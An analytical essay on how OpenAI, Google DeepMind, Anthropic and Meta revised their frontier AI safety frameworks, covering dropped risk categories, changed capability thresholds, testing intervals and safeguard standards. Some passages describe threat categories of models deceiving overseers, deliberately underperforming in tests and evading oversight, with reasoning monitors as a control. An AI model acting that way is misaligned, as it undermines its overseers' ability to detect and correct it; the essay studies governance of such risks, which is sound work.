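Besides the five tests, OpenAI argued that many persuasion risks need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the post that announced version 2, says the company would handle them outside the framework, through its Model Spec (its published rules for how its models should behave), limits on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse, including influence operations (organised, often covert attempts to sway public opinion). OpenAI also pointed to its work on C2PA, a technical standard for recording where a piece of media came from, and to its support for state bills on the subject in Florida and California.

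These measures differ from the old category. The Model Spec guides what a model will do, whereas the Beta's levels concerned what it could do if someone got past its refusals or stole its weights. Limits on campaigning work only if users obey them or OpenAI catches those who don't, and an investigation starts only once people are using the model. None of the three requires OpenAI to delay a release because a model is too persuasive. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company would stop assessing its models for this risk before release, although OpenAI says it still studies their persuasive abilities.

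The removal therefore narrowed the framework's coverage, and OpenAI announced it in both the change log and the post. Part of the old category survived in Version 2's *research categories*, which OpenAI studies without setting High or Critical levels. One covers models that deceive their overseers, and another covers models that can carry out long attacks, including social engineering, without human direction. These overlap with the Beta's tests on OpenAI's employees, but not with its tests on voters and donors.

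### The dispute over the removal

Goldman and Kahn collected reactions from outside experts within a day, and the experts disagreed. One argument for removal, made by an anonymous safety researcher at another organisation, is that manipulation is hard to evaluate before release. A laboratory test can show how far a chatbot moves opinions, but the effect on a country depends on who uses it, how many people they reach and what the other side does. For example, there is no agreed way to measure whether a model matches a country-wide change agent, as OpenAI's old High level required.

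The difficulty of measuring persuasion is a good reason to distrust a precise rating, but a weaker reason to give up testing. OpenAI had already designed several tests, and it relies on indirect measures for biological weapons too. It could also have made persuasion a research category, which it describes as a group for abilities that do not meet its five criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. OpenAI put nuclear risk in that group partly because it could not fully study it. The difficulty of measurement therefore explains why OpenAI dropped the risk levels for persuasion better than it explains why OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework.

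The same researcher called persuasion a more amorphous and ambivalent danger than a chemical attack or a cyberattack. Persuasion does have good uses. Goldman and Kahn cite work from Cornell and MIT in which conversations with a chatbot led people to question conspiracy theories, and a company that capped persuasiveness would lose some of that benefit. But biology and hacking skills also have good uses, and OpenAI says it expects some of AI's greatest benefits to come from its tracked categories. Good uses affect how a company should design its safeguards, but they seem to have little bearing on whether it should track the danger.

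The researcher's remaining point was that terms of service are a reasonable way to deal with malicious persuasion. This is most convincing for ordinary cases, such as a campaign that uses ChatGPT to write misleading leaflets. OpenAI can see that activity, ban the account and learn from it, and each leaflet does little harm. The point is less convincing for the Beta's Critical level, where a model could talk almost anyone into acting against their own interest. Ordinary enforcement would be a weak defence against such a model, which could also persuade the people who enforce the rules.

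Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI who founded a group that fights manipulated media, called the removal of persuasion a mistake "given the increasing persuasive power of LLMs" (large language models). He also wondered whether OpenAI was chasing revenue. His first point is sound, because thresholds exist to catch rising abilities, but it doesn't show how close the models of 2025 were to a dangerous level. His suggestion about revenue is speculation, though the removal did free OpenAI from a possible barrier to release.

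Courtney Radsch, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, objected that the decision ignored context. She argued that persuasion could be existentially dangerous to children, to people who know little about AI and to people in authoritarian states. A defender of OpenAI could answer that ordinary product safety rules should cover harm to individual users, however grave, because the framework deals with harm to thousands at once. That reply is more convincing for children than for people in authoritarian states, where the government could use the same tool on an entire population.

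Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI governance lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, said it would be a troubling trend if companies gave risks a lower priority just as their systems were "inching up" on them. Her objection applies beyond persuasion, since limits don't constrain a company that can redraw its list of risks whenever it nears a limit. But OpenAI's published ratings for persuasion were Medium and did not show that High was imminent, so they don't establish that the company was avoiding a threshold it was about to cross. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a research institute, read the change as a possible shift towards treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, and noted that experts still contest how persuasive AI is in politics.

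The two sides mostly agree that persuasion differs from a biological weapon, but they disagree about whether a company can wait to see manipulation before acting. Monitoring after release can work if campaigns grow slowly and leave traces. But if a very persuasive model can do lasting damage before anyone notices, only testing for persuasion before release helps, and OpenAI no longer promises to do that.

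### Developments since the removal

In September 2025, a few weeks after the EU duties began to apply, Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction to OpenAI by adding a threshold for harmful manipulation in version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025). A model reaches this threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings the company has identified, in a way that could reasonably cause extra harm on a severe scale. In iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*, company leaders say the threshold builds on their research into how generative AI manipulates people.

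Google DeepMind accepted much of the reasoning that counts against persuasion under OpenAI's last test. It wrote that manipulation does harm at a "lower velocity" and that society can defend itself against large-scale misuse. It used those points to argue against costly security for the model's weights, but it kept manipulation on its list of dangers. An internal body must approve a safety case before a model that reaches the threshold can go to outside users. The company calls the threshold exploratory and may change it substantially, and it decides which settings count as high-stakes. Even so, the framework now covers more dangers, including one that the company treats as slower and easier to repair than a biological attack.

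OpenAI may yet reconsider its position on persuasion. In August 2026 it said it was rewriting its framework, after its Astra model came close to a critical threshold for cyberattacks (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The changes described at the time concerned monitoring, alignment and security during development, not persuasion.

### OpenAI's other changes to the list

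Persuasion was the only danger that OpenAI moved out of the framework by name, but version 2 rearranged most of the rest.

| Danger | Beta | Version 2 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Tracked | Tracked | Same |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | Tracked | Same |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked | Research category | Narrower |
| AI that improves AI | Tracked, within autonomy | Tracked separately | Same |
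| AI that replicates or acts alone for long periods | Tracked, within autonomy | Research categories | Narrower |
| AI that deliberately underperforms in tests | Not listed | Research category | Wider |
| AI that undermines its safeguards | Partly tracked, as deception | Research category | Mixed |
| Unknown dangers | Standing search | No separate provision | Narrower |

The move to a research category matters because the duties there are lighter and a research category cannot stop a release by itself. OpenAI promises to develop its account of the threat, work on better tests and share summaries of its findings "where feasible". It also lists a "potential response" for each category, some of them substantial. The one for long-range autonomy is to require a report on safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour if the model reaches High in any tracked category.

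OpenAI argued that a chatbot can't supply the hardest parts of building a nuclear weapon, because governments keep much of the necessary knowledge secret and builders need fissile material and special equipment. It added that it can't fully study the problem without classified information. It still trains its models to refuse dangerous requests about weapons and tests whether they do. OpenAI's argument is a fairly strong case for putting biology first, though it says much less about radiological weapons, which don't need a working nuclear device. The framework still covers chemical weapons, but OpenAI gives priority to biological tests and uses their results as indicators for the whole biological and chemical category.

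The treatment of autonomy was more contentious. The Beta had a single category for models that act on their own, and a model counted as Critical if it could survive and copy itself in the wild with minimal instruction. Version 2 makes self-improvement a tracked category, though the Beta already covered AI research under autonomy. Self-replication no longer belongs to a tracked category. OpenAI said that its understanding of that threat was not mature enough for the scrutiny such a category requires.

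OpenAI's listed response to dangerous self-replication is to make it a tracked category, so the company would have to write thresholds and safeguards around the time it found that a model posed the danger. Uncertainty about a threat can justify setting a rough threshold as easily as setting none, especially since OpenAI had called its estimates for all the levels speculative in 2023.

The Beta also covered "unknown unknowns", dangers not yet identified. A dedicated team had to look for them, make the case for adding new categories and include its findings in a monthly report to the company's leaders and board. In version 2, OpenAI instead reviews its tracked categories "periodically or when we learn significant new information". A standing search with a named team and a monthly deadline is easier to check than a periodic review, though naming new concerns, such as deliberate underperformance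 in tests, arguably does more good than keeping an open category for unknown ones. None of the twelve items in OpenAI's change log mentions the removal of this search. One says that the company uses a "holistic process" to choose what to track, which at most partly announces the change.

### Changes at Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta

Google DeepMind revised its framework once in this period. In May 2024 it had named misaligned AI and chemical, radiological and nuclear risks as candidates for later versions. Version 2.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), from February 2025, added misaligned AI and widened the biological category to cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Two months later, OpenAI moved radiological and nuclear risks out of its tracked list. Widening the category made less practical difference than it seems, because Google DeepMind was already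 testing models for the added risks outside the framework. The new category also lacks the old one's separate threshold for helping experts develop new biological threats.

The other addition is *deceptive alignment*, which Google DeepMind defines as the risk that an AI system purposefully undermines human control. The company did not say how likely this is. It set two levels based on a model's instrumental reasoning, its ability to work out steps towards a goal. At the first, the model understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that, without further safeguards, the company can't rule out serious loss of control. To address this, it proposes an automated monitor that reads the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. At the second level, the company can't rule out the danger even with this monitoring, and it lists only future research as a response.

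This widened the framework, since the first version had dealt mainly with people who misuse models. The section is tentative, however, and says what AI developers "should" do, while other sections describe Google DeepMind's own process. Seven months later, version 3.0 labelled the section "illustrative only" and said the monitor "may be applied" in internal deployments, where the earlier version had proposed using it in high-stakes ones. Version 3.0 did add a firmer rule in a related area. If a model can greatly accelerate AI research, Google DeepMind must approve a safety case, which takes possible misalignment into account, before large-scale internal use.

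Version 2.0 also dropped the first version's threshold for models that could acquire resources and use them to run copies of themselves on rented hardware. Google DeepMind explained in a footnote that its section on misalignment now covered most of the advanced risk. For deliberate misuse, it judged that ordinary deployment safeguards and level 2 security on RAND's scale would be enough.

The explanation is only partly convincing. The old threshold concerned misuse, such as a criminal telling a model to spread and sustain itself, which the model could do without deceiving anyone. The recommended security level doesn't justify dropping the threshold either, because Google DeepMind keeps its chemical, biological and cyber thresholds, which have the same level. The decision therefore rests on the company's judgment that this kind of misuse needs no special safeguards at release. The footnote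 cites the company's threat models for that judgment but doesn't describe them. *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the company's announcement, presents deceptive alignment as a key update and mentions neither the lost threshold nor the wider category for weapons.

Anthropic also narrowed its treatment of self-replication. In version 2.0, from October 2024, it replaced its threshold for autonomous replication with a "checkpoint" for autonomous work in general, and added a threshold for AI that automates AI research. Within seven months, all three companies had stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself across rented computers as enough to cross a capability threshold, though for different reasons. All three had kept or added a threshold for AI research.

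Version 2.0 of Anthropic's framework narrowed its coverage of cyberattacks. The first version had defined ASL-3 partly by a substantial increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse, which was broad enough to include a cyber catastrophe. Version 2.0 tied the higher safeguards to specific thresholds for weapons and AI research, which made the weapons threshold clearer, and listed cyber operations as an ability that needed further investigation. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both continued to track cyberattacks with their own thresholds.

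Meta's first framework, from February 2025, covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. It has no category for persuasion or for models that escape human control, but these omissions did not loosen an earlier framework, because Meta had none. The framework matters more here for its influence on other companies. Two of the tests that OpenAI adopted that April, "net new" and "instantaneous or irremediable", were already in Meta's text, and the second is one of the two tests that are hardest for persuasion to meet.

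## Capability thresholds and how often models must be tested

For each danger on its list, a company also has to decide how capable a model must be to count as dangerous and how often to test it. The company can loosen its framework without changing the list by setting the threshold at a more extreme ability or by waiting longer between tests.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

In its Beta framework, OpenAI rated each danger on four levels, from Low to Critical. In version 2, it kept only High and Critical and defined each in general terms. A High model significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, while a Critical model creates a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent". OpenAI wrote in its change log that it dropped Low and Medium because they "were not operationally involved" in its work.

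OpenAI had some reason to drop the Low and Medium levels. One critic, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* on LessWrong, argued that every model OpenAI builds is at least Low, any decent model is by now at least Medium, and everyone had agreed that OpenAI could release Medium models. The critic still regretted the change, because four levels gave outsiders a scale on which to place a model. In the Beta, for example, OpenAI rated a model Medium for cyberattacks if it made attackers much more productive, such as by doubling their productivity. A reader who now learns only that a model is below High can't tell whether it has passed that point. OpenAI still promises to publish test results for each tracked category with major releases, but outsiders no longer have a common scale on which to place them.

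OpenAI also rewrote the two levels it kept, and this matters more because they determine what the company must do.

| Danger and level | Beta | Version 2 | Bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical, High | An expert can develop a new threat, or a person with basic training can create a threat | A novice can create a known threat | Higher |
| Biological and chemical, Critical | An expert can develop a highly dangerous new threat, anyone can create a known one, or the model can run the whole process | The first or third of these | Higher |
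| Cyberattacks, High | The model develops valuable exploits against hardened targets unaided, or carries out a detailed attack plan unaided | The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably hardened targets | Mostly lower |
| Cyberattacks, Critical | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws in all software, or plans and executes new attacks from a general goal | The same, but with "many" hardened critical systems in place of all software | Lower |
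| AI research, High | The model does open-ended tasks that are a significant step towards self-improvement | The model helps as much as a strong mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | Probably higher |
| AI research, Critical | The model can do AI research fully autonomously | The model is a superhuman research scientist, or makes progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months | Higher |

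OpenAI's biological thresholds became harder to reach. Under the Beta, a model scored High if it enabled an expert to develop even a weak new threat, because OpenAI regarded this as an early sign of catastrophic new threats with few or no defences. Version 2 drops this early sign, and helping an expert develop a new threat crosses a threshold only if the threat is highly dangerous.

The Beta also rated a model Critical if it would let anyone create a known threat. Under version 2 the same model is only High, so OpenAI can keep developing it and release it with safeguards. This follows from the new meaning of Critical, since helping more people make a known pathogen worsens an existing threat rather than creating a new one. But much of the risk depends on how many people can make a weapon, which was the reason OpenAI gave for the old rule.

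OpenAI, by contrast, mostly tightened its cyber thresholds. The old Critical level required a model to exploit unknown flaws across all software projects, and a model could be extremely dangerous long before it could do that. The new wording is stricter because a less capable model can meet it.

The new thresholds for AI research depend more on what happens inside OpenAI. One of the Beta's examples for Critical was a model that found and confirmed a way to halve the computing power needed for a given result, and OpenAI could test for this directly. Version 2 instead refers to a "superhuman" research scientist, with a second measure based on speed. OpenAI's example is moving from one generation of models to the next in four weeks, a pace that must last for several months. OpenAI describes this measure as a lagging indicator, so it would confirm the danger only after the acceleration had been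 under way for some time.

*OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about the Beta, expressed hope that OpenAI would lower its thresholds in the final version. OpenAI did so only for cyberattacks.

Version 2 did improve the definitions in one way, by tying their baselines to specific years. OpenAI compares a model's help to novices with what they could do using the tools of 2021, and it compares gains in AI research with the pace of 2024. Without a fixed year, the baseline would rise as AI models became ordinary tools, and each new model would look like a small step beyond the last. OpenAI's change log gives the general meaning of the two levels but doesn't mention the dropped conditions.

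### Anthropic's named thresholds

The first version of Anthropic's policy defined levels for whole models. Anthropic based these AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on biosafety levels, but noted that the highest biosafety levels cover pathogens that exist, whereas the higher ASLs described systems that nobody had built. It compared writing the policy to "building the airplane while flying it". Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 and promised to define ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model.

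In version 2.0 of its framework, Anthropic replaced the general descriptions with named thresholds for weapons and AI research. It added to them in version 2.1, which lists four thresholds.

| Threshold | Ability | Change in version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain weapons and use them | Already covered |
| CBRN-4 | Substantially improves the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state with expert teams | Added |
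| AI R&D-4 | Fully automates the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | Split from a joint threshold |
| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically accelerates the growth of effective compute | Split from a joint threshold |

CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. The named thresholds let Anthropic match its safeguards to each danger. For instance, a model that can automate AI research needs better protection against theft, but not necessarily filters that stop users from getting help with weapons.

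The thresholds were hard to apply even after companies had named them. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached AI R&D-4, but added that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgment than it would like. The threshold describes a model that could do all of an entry-level researcher's job, which is hard to test.

Anthropic also weakened its commitments on model autonomy. The first version of its framework tested for autonomy with tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. From version 2.0, a model that can do a wide range of such tasks reaches only a checkpoint. Anthropic will then share an update, start testing for the full research thresholds and "aim to have met (or be close to meeting)" the ASL-3 security standard, which binds the company much less than a requirement to meet the standard would.

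#### The promise to define ASL-4

Anthropic weakened its promise about ASL-4. By March 2025, it had described the CBRN-4 abilities that it expects to require ASL-4 safeguards, but it hadn't defined the safeguards and planned to do so "in a future update". Version 2.2 changed only a footnote on insiders, so the safeguards were still undefined when the EU duties began.

The new deadline is also later. Anthropic now promises to describe the safeguards for each threshold "as soon as feasible", and at the latest before it trains or deploys a model that reaches that threshold. Under the old promise, the company would have had to define ASL-4 while its models were still a full level below it. That gap was useful because some safeguards take a long time to build, such as ASL-4 security, which Anthropic describes as protection against theft by states.

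In 2023 Anthropic had argued that safeguards for distant levels "would almost certainly not stand the test of time" if it defined them too early. This is a good reason to wait, but it doesn't explain the weaker promise, because Anthropic had already allowed for the difficulty when it promised, in the same document, to define ASL-4 one level ahead.

### Google DeepMind's thresholds and the lost "2x"

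The first version of Google DeepMind's biological threshold referred to non-experts who develop known biological threats. Version 2.0 covers a model that can "significantly assist a low-resourced actor" with scientific protocols and so substantially increase that actor's ability to cause mass casualties. This change widened the group from people without expertise to people without much money or equipment, but raised the level of harm required to meet the threshold. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

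A model reaches one of the company's cyber thresholds if it cuts the cost of high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more compared with the AI tools of 2024. The number makes the threshold easier to check, but the baseline favors the company because it leaves out the help that attackers already got from 2024 models.

Until September 2025, the threshold for AI research also included a numerical example, a doubling from the 2020 to 2024 baseline. Version 3.0 removed the example and changed the baseline to "historical rates".

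Suppose AI progress was steady from 2020 to 2024, then ran at 1.6 times that pace in 2025 and, because of the company's models, at twice that pace in 2026. Under the old wording, the pace of 2026 matches the example exactly. Under the new wording, the company could compare 2026 with 2025, find an acceleration of only 25%, and conclude that this was not substantial. It could also choose the older baseline and reach the same answer as under the old wording. An outsider could not show that either choice broke the framework.

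According to Zhu, the company announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. Zhu also found that removing a number was a recurring pattern among the study's 69 material changes to triggers and thresholds.

Google DeepMind could have clarified its number for a doubling of AI progress, though a defender could say that nobody knows how to measure such a doubling, so the number gave a false sense of precision. Anthropic clarified a similar threshold in 2026. Version 3.0 of its policy had a threshold for AI that compresses two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic later acknowledged that readers could take this to mean either twice the progress in AI abilities or twice the productivity of researchers. In version 3.1, it specified the first meaning and kept the dates.

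### Testing intervals

Because a model could cross a threshold undetected between tests, all three companies' first frameworks scheduled tests based on effective compute. Two also set a time limit, since fine-tuning and better tools can improve a model even when its compute stays the same.

| Company | First framework | Framework in force in August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Whenever effective compute more than doubles or there is a major algorithmic breakthrough | Before each covered release, and at a chosen point in development if forecasts justify it |
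| Anthropic | After every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months | After a fourfold increase, or six months of accumulated improvements |
| Google DeepMind | Every sixfold increase in effective compute, and after every three months of fine-tuning | "Regularly" |

OpenAI's original rule was the strictest on compute. In a summary quoted in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the company said it would evaluate all its frontier models "at every 2x effective compute increase during training runs". The Beta framework also more generally required OpenAI to test as often as necessary to catch any non-trivial change in ability.

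Version 2 ties testing mainly to releases. It covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, any AI agent that substantially extends what AI agents can do (even if only OpenAI's staff use it), and significant changes in how people can use an existing model. OpenAI says it will also test during development, but it has to choose when to do so only if its own forecasts suggest that the unreleased model could pose a severe risk. None of the twelve items in the change log mentions the end of the doubling rule. The post announcing version 2 has a heading about "more frequent testing", so people who read only the post would not expect OpenAI to have dropped a testing duty.

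Google DeepMind removed its numerical testing intervals altogether. It intends to test its most powerful models regularly, as well as any model that might show an exceptional jump in ability. It also keeps the early warning tests from the first version, each with an "alert threshold" meant to flag when a model might become dangerous before the next round of tests. To set that threshold, the company must know how far a model could improve before the next round, which depends on when that round is. Google DeepMind may well have an internal schedule, and it says it may test more often if progress speeds up. But without a published interval, outsiders can't judge whether the threshold leaves enough room.

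### One year under each rule

Suppose a company keeps fine-tuning its models while its effective compute doubles every three months, growing sixteenfold in a year.

| Rule | Tests in the year | When | Most growth in compute between tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Beta | 4 | Months 3, 6, 9 and 12 | Twofold |
| Anthropic, version 1.0 | 4 | Months 3, 6, 9 and 12 | Twofold |
| Anthropic, versions 2.0 to 2.2 | 2 | Months 6 and 12 | Fourfold |
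| Google DeepMind, version 1.0 | 5 | The same four, and about month 8 | Twofold |
| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 | No fixed number | "Regularly" | No limit |
| OpenAI, version 2 | No fixed number | Before covered releases | No limit |

Google DeepMind's extra test comes from the sixfold rule, because compute growing at this pace increases sixfold in just under eight months. OpenAI's Beta rule applies only when compute more than doubles, so the example assumes growth slightly faster than the stated rate.

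Anthropic's number halves because of the time limit, since the compute rule is the same in both versions. The effect of the change therefore depends on how fast compute grows. If compute stayed flat while the company's models improved in other ways, Anthropic would still go from four tests a year to two. If compute doubled every month, it would quadruple every two months, and the new version would require six tests a year. The old version would require eight, because it would add quarterly tests in months 3 and 9. Anthropic therefore relaxed its rule most for periods when improvement comes mainly from fine-tuning and better tools, which is the hardest kind to measure.

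The longer gap between tests also reduces the margin for error. Anthropic's first version required a sixfold "buffer", meaning that its tests should flag a model while it was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from danger. A model that barely passes one test still has a threefold margin at the next if effective compute doubles in between, but only a 1.5-fold margin if it quadruples.

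In its 2024 review, Anthropic admitted that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that existing techniques could not predict such buffers with confidence. It thought the risk was minimal because abilities were improving smoothly. Uncertainty about the buffer is a reason to test more often, but Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests in the same revision.

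### The case against fixed intervals

Anthropic said it made the change because testing every three months had led its teams to put frequent evaluations ahead of thorough ones and better methods. Its latest round of tests had finished three days late, and it said the extra days had produced better results. A rushed test can be worse than none if it wrongly suggests that a model is safe. Anthropic also disclosed that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.

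These are real problems, but they don't show that six months is the right interval. Needing three extra days would justify a short grace period. Anthropic also doesn't say that the schedule was why the techniques were left out, and they don't take long to apply.

A company can combine quick, frequent tests with slower, thorough ones. Anthropic partly does this by first running a preliminary assessment to find out whether a model has improved enough to need full testing. This commitment is weak because Anthropic promises to run the preliminary assessment only "routinely". A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, objected to that word and proposed committing to a comprehensive assessment at least every six months. This would have added little burden for Anthropic if it intended to keep to its own schedule.

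When it announced version 2 of its framework, OpenAI said that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, "sometimes without major new training runs". A rule that counts only training compute could miss such improvements, so the company built quick automated tests, which it checks with "deep dives" by experts. Tying tests to releases can also mean frequent testing. By April 2025, OpenAI had published findings under its framework for six releases, including GPT-4o, o1 and GPT-4.5.

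This is a good argument for adding a trigger but a weaker one for removing the old one. The Beta already required tests after a major algorithmic breakthrough, and effective compute takes better algorithms into account. Automated tests also make it easier to test during training. Removing the old trigger matters most for models that OpenAI hasn't released, because Version 2 requires safeguards during development once a model is Critical, and the company can only know that a model has reached that level by testing it before release.

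The old numbers were somewhat arbitrary. Three companies facing similar dangers chose twofold, fourfold and sixfold increases, and none of these marks the point where a model becomes dangerous. A schedule is still useful because it lets outsiders know when a test is due. Anthropic could report that it was three days late only because it had set a date.

### Fine-tuned, distilled and quantised models

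Companies often make new models from existing ones. They can fine-tune a model, *distil* it by training a smaller model to imitate it, or *quantise* it by storing its weights less precisely so that it runs more cheaply. OpenAI says in a footnote to version 2 of its framework that if the original model was below High, a model made in any of these ways "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless there is reason to believe that its abilities have increased significantly.

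The footnote makes sense for quantised models, which are rarely more capable than the original, and it usually makes sense for distilled ones. Fine-tuning is different because it is often meant to make a model better at something. A model trained further on laboratory protocols, for example, might become much more useful to someone making a pathogen, even if its general abilities barely change.

The exception for significant increases is meant to catch such cases, but OpenAI may need to test a model to find out whether it applies. Removing the Medium level makes this problem worse because the footnote treats a model just below High the same as one far below it, although a small improvement could take only the first across the threshold.

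OpenAI also weakened a related promise about how it tests. Under the Beta, it would test versions of each model fine-tuned for a particular kind of misuse, to see the worst that someone could do with the model. In version 2, OpenAI adjusts its methods to the access people will have, and gives such fine-tuning as an example for models whose weights it will release. This is reasonable if outsiders can't fine-tune the model, and OpenAI does say that letting customers fine-tune a model can require new tests. But attackers who steal the weights can fine-tune the model whatever access OpenAI planned to give.

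Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised the company for leaving its reduced testing of fine-tuned models off its list of changes. He is right about the footnote, which none of the list's twelve items mentions, and Zhu uses this omission as a prime example of a silent weakening. It is less clear whether the list also omits the narrower use of fine-tuning in tests. One item covers the relevant part of the framework, saying that OpenAI now gives "more detail" on how it draws out a model's abilities and will consider a range of techniques, but it doesn't mention that the promise is weaker.

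## The safeguards a dangerous model must have

Once a model crosses a threshold, the company has to protect it against misuse and theft. A framework can require specific measures, such as keeping records of conversations for 30 days, or it can require the company to show a result, for example that criminals are unlikely to steal the model. Building codes involve the same choice, since they can require two staircases or require that everyone can get out within three minutes.

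A list of required measures is easy to check, because the company either kept the records for 30 days or didn't. But a company can do everything on its list and still fail to stop an attack nobody foresaw when the list was written. A list can also tie the company to old measures after better ones appear. A required result avoids both problems, since it concerns the danger itself and leaves the company free to choose the means. However, someone, usually the company itself, has to judge whether the company has achieved that result, and phrases such as "highly unlikely" leave a lot of room for judgment.

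### Anthropic's move from measures to results

The first version of Anthropic's framework promised both results and specific measures. Non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal the weights of an ASL-3 model, and states could steal them only at significant expense. Before release, world-class experts would have to attack the protected model and fail to get significant help with a catastrophe. Anthropic also listed many specific measures. Staff would use the weights through managed interfaces instead of downloading them, sensitive actions would need more than one person, and the company would search its premises for intruders and set decoys to catch attackers.

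In version 2.0, Anthropic replaced most of this list with two standards that describe results. The ASL-3 Deployment Standard covers misuse, and the ASL-3 Security Standard covers theft. Each standard has a set of criteria, and Anthropic must explain in a Safeguards Report how it has met them.

Anthropic dropped its fixed minimum period for keeping logs. In version 1.0 of its policy, the inputs and outputs of an ASL-3 model "should be retained for at least 30 days". In version 2.0, Anthropic's examples of ways to deal with misuse include "any necessary retention of logs for these activities". Under this wording, Anthropic could delete the logs after a week if it judged that it no longer needed them, which would have breached version 1.0.

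| Subject | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert attacks on the safeguards | Experts get no significant help, with many dozens of hours of attacks expected per topic | Realistic attackers are highly unlikely to get major help consistently, with no hours set | Looser |
| Logs | At least 30 days | As necessary | Looser |
| Repairing a newly found weakness | Promptly, for example in half the time in which a catastrophe could happen | Fast enough that the system doesn't meaningfully help attackers | Similar |
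| Theft by states | Possible only at significant expense | Out of scope if a state specifically targets Anthropic | Looser |
| Mapping of threats | No separate ASL-3 duty | A compelling case that the company has mapped the threats | Tighter |
| Security staff | Enough funding for "substantial capacity" | Roughly 5–10% of employees expected | Tighter |
| Checks on security | Penetration tests and a dedicated team of in-house attackers | A plan for audits, expected to include independent testing | Tighter |
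| Renewal | No fixed date | Company leaders approve the safeguards again at least once a year | Tighter |

Anthropic loosened several measures and tightened the process for showing that its safeguards work. The new repair rule is similar to the one in version 1.0, because the fraction in that version was only an example and the new wording concerns the same danger.

Anthropic said in its changelog that it wanted to adapt its safeguards "more flexibly" as its understanding improved. A good argument for this is that the number of hours experts spend attacking a model is a poor measure of how well they attack it. Anthropic also points out that a sensible pass mark depends on its other defences, because a company that quickly notices and repairs *jailbreaks* (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) can tolerate more of them than one that takes a month.

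This argument justifies dropping the list, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic also lowered the required results. A model that gives detailed, dangerous instructions in one attempt out of twenty would arguably have failed the test in version 1.0, which required that the experts get no such help. It might pass in version 2.0, which requires that attackers be unable to get help "consistently". Version 2.0 also compares that help with what attackers could get from "other available tools", so the test becomes easier to pass as those tools improve.

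Anthropic announced the switch to results openly, but when it changed the list of attackers its security has to stop, it called the change a clarification. The changelog shows that the list changed, but not that Anthropic dropped its promise about the cost to states. In Zhu's terms, the change was only partially announced. The changelog was more direct about ASL-2, the standard for less capable models. Anthropic removed that standard's protection against attackers who distil a copy of a model from its answers, arguing that models at that level weren't dangerous enough to need it.

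Anthropic kept some of the old detail outside the framework. On the day version 2.0 took effect, it published "non-binding descriptions" of its planned ASL-3 safeguards. For deployment, it planned four layers of defence: controls on who gets access, filters that check questions and answers as the model writes, slower checks for suspicious conversations, and rapid repair of jailbreaks. For security, it planned to replace permanent high-privilege access to the weights with temporary access that a colleague must approve, and to plant fake weights as decoys. Some of these plans are more demanding than the 2023 list, but Anthropic can abandon them without changing its framework.

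Version 2.1 did not change the ASL-3 standards, but it gave more detail on the safeguards for AI research. For a model that can do all the work of an entry-level researcher, Anthropic requires ASL-3 security and a written case that identifies the main risks from a model pursuing the wrong goals and explains how the company has reduced them. As with the deployment standard, Anthropic must argue that it has achieved a required result but can choose how to achieve it.

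### The insiders that ASL-3 no longer covers

Model weights are especially hard to protect from employees, because some of them need to work with the weights to do their jobs. In versions 2.0 and 2.1, Anthropic included its own employees among the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. In a footnote, it promised controls to "mitigate most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled employees whom a government has recruited or coerced.

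In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 14 May 2025, Anthropic promises controls only against "basic insider risk" and excludes all "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders". It defines a basic insider as someone with no permanent or temporary access to "systems that process model weights", and a sophisticated insider as someone who has permanent access to them or can request temporary access.

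These definitions depend on access, not skill. An engineer whose job gives her access to the weights counts as sophisticated even if she only copies them onto a drive, while an expert hacker in the sales department counts as basic.

| Type of insider | Versions 2.0 and 2.1 | Version 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Has no access and isn't working for a state | Covered | Covered |
| Has or can request access and isn't working for a state | Covered by the promise on "most" insider risk | Excluded |
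| Is working for a state but isn't highly sophisticated | Covered by the footnote, though the main text casts doubt on this | Excluded |
| Is working for a state and is highly sophisticated | Excluded | Excluded |

The change for insiders working for a state is smaller than it looks, because the main text of versions 2.0 and 2.1 already excluded state programmes that targeted Anthropic through "insider compromise". That exclusion was hard to reconcile with the old footnote. The change is bigger for employees who might steal the weights for money, for a rival company or out of conviction. Anthropic used to count them among the threats ASL-3 security had to address, and it now excludes any of them who have access or can request it.

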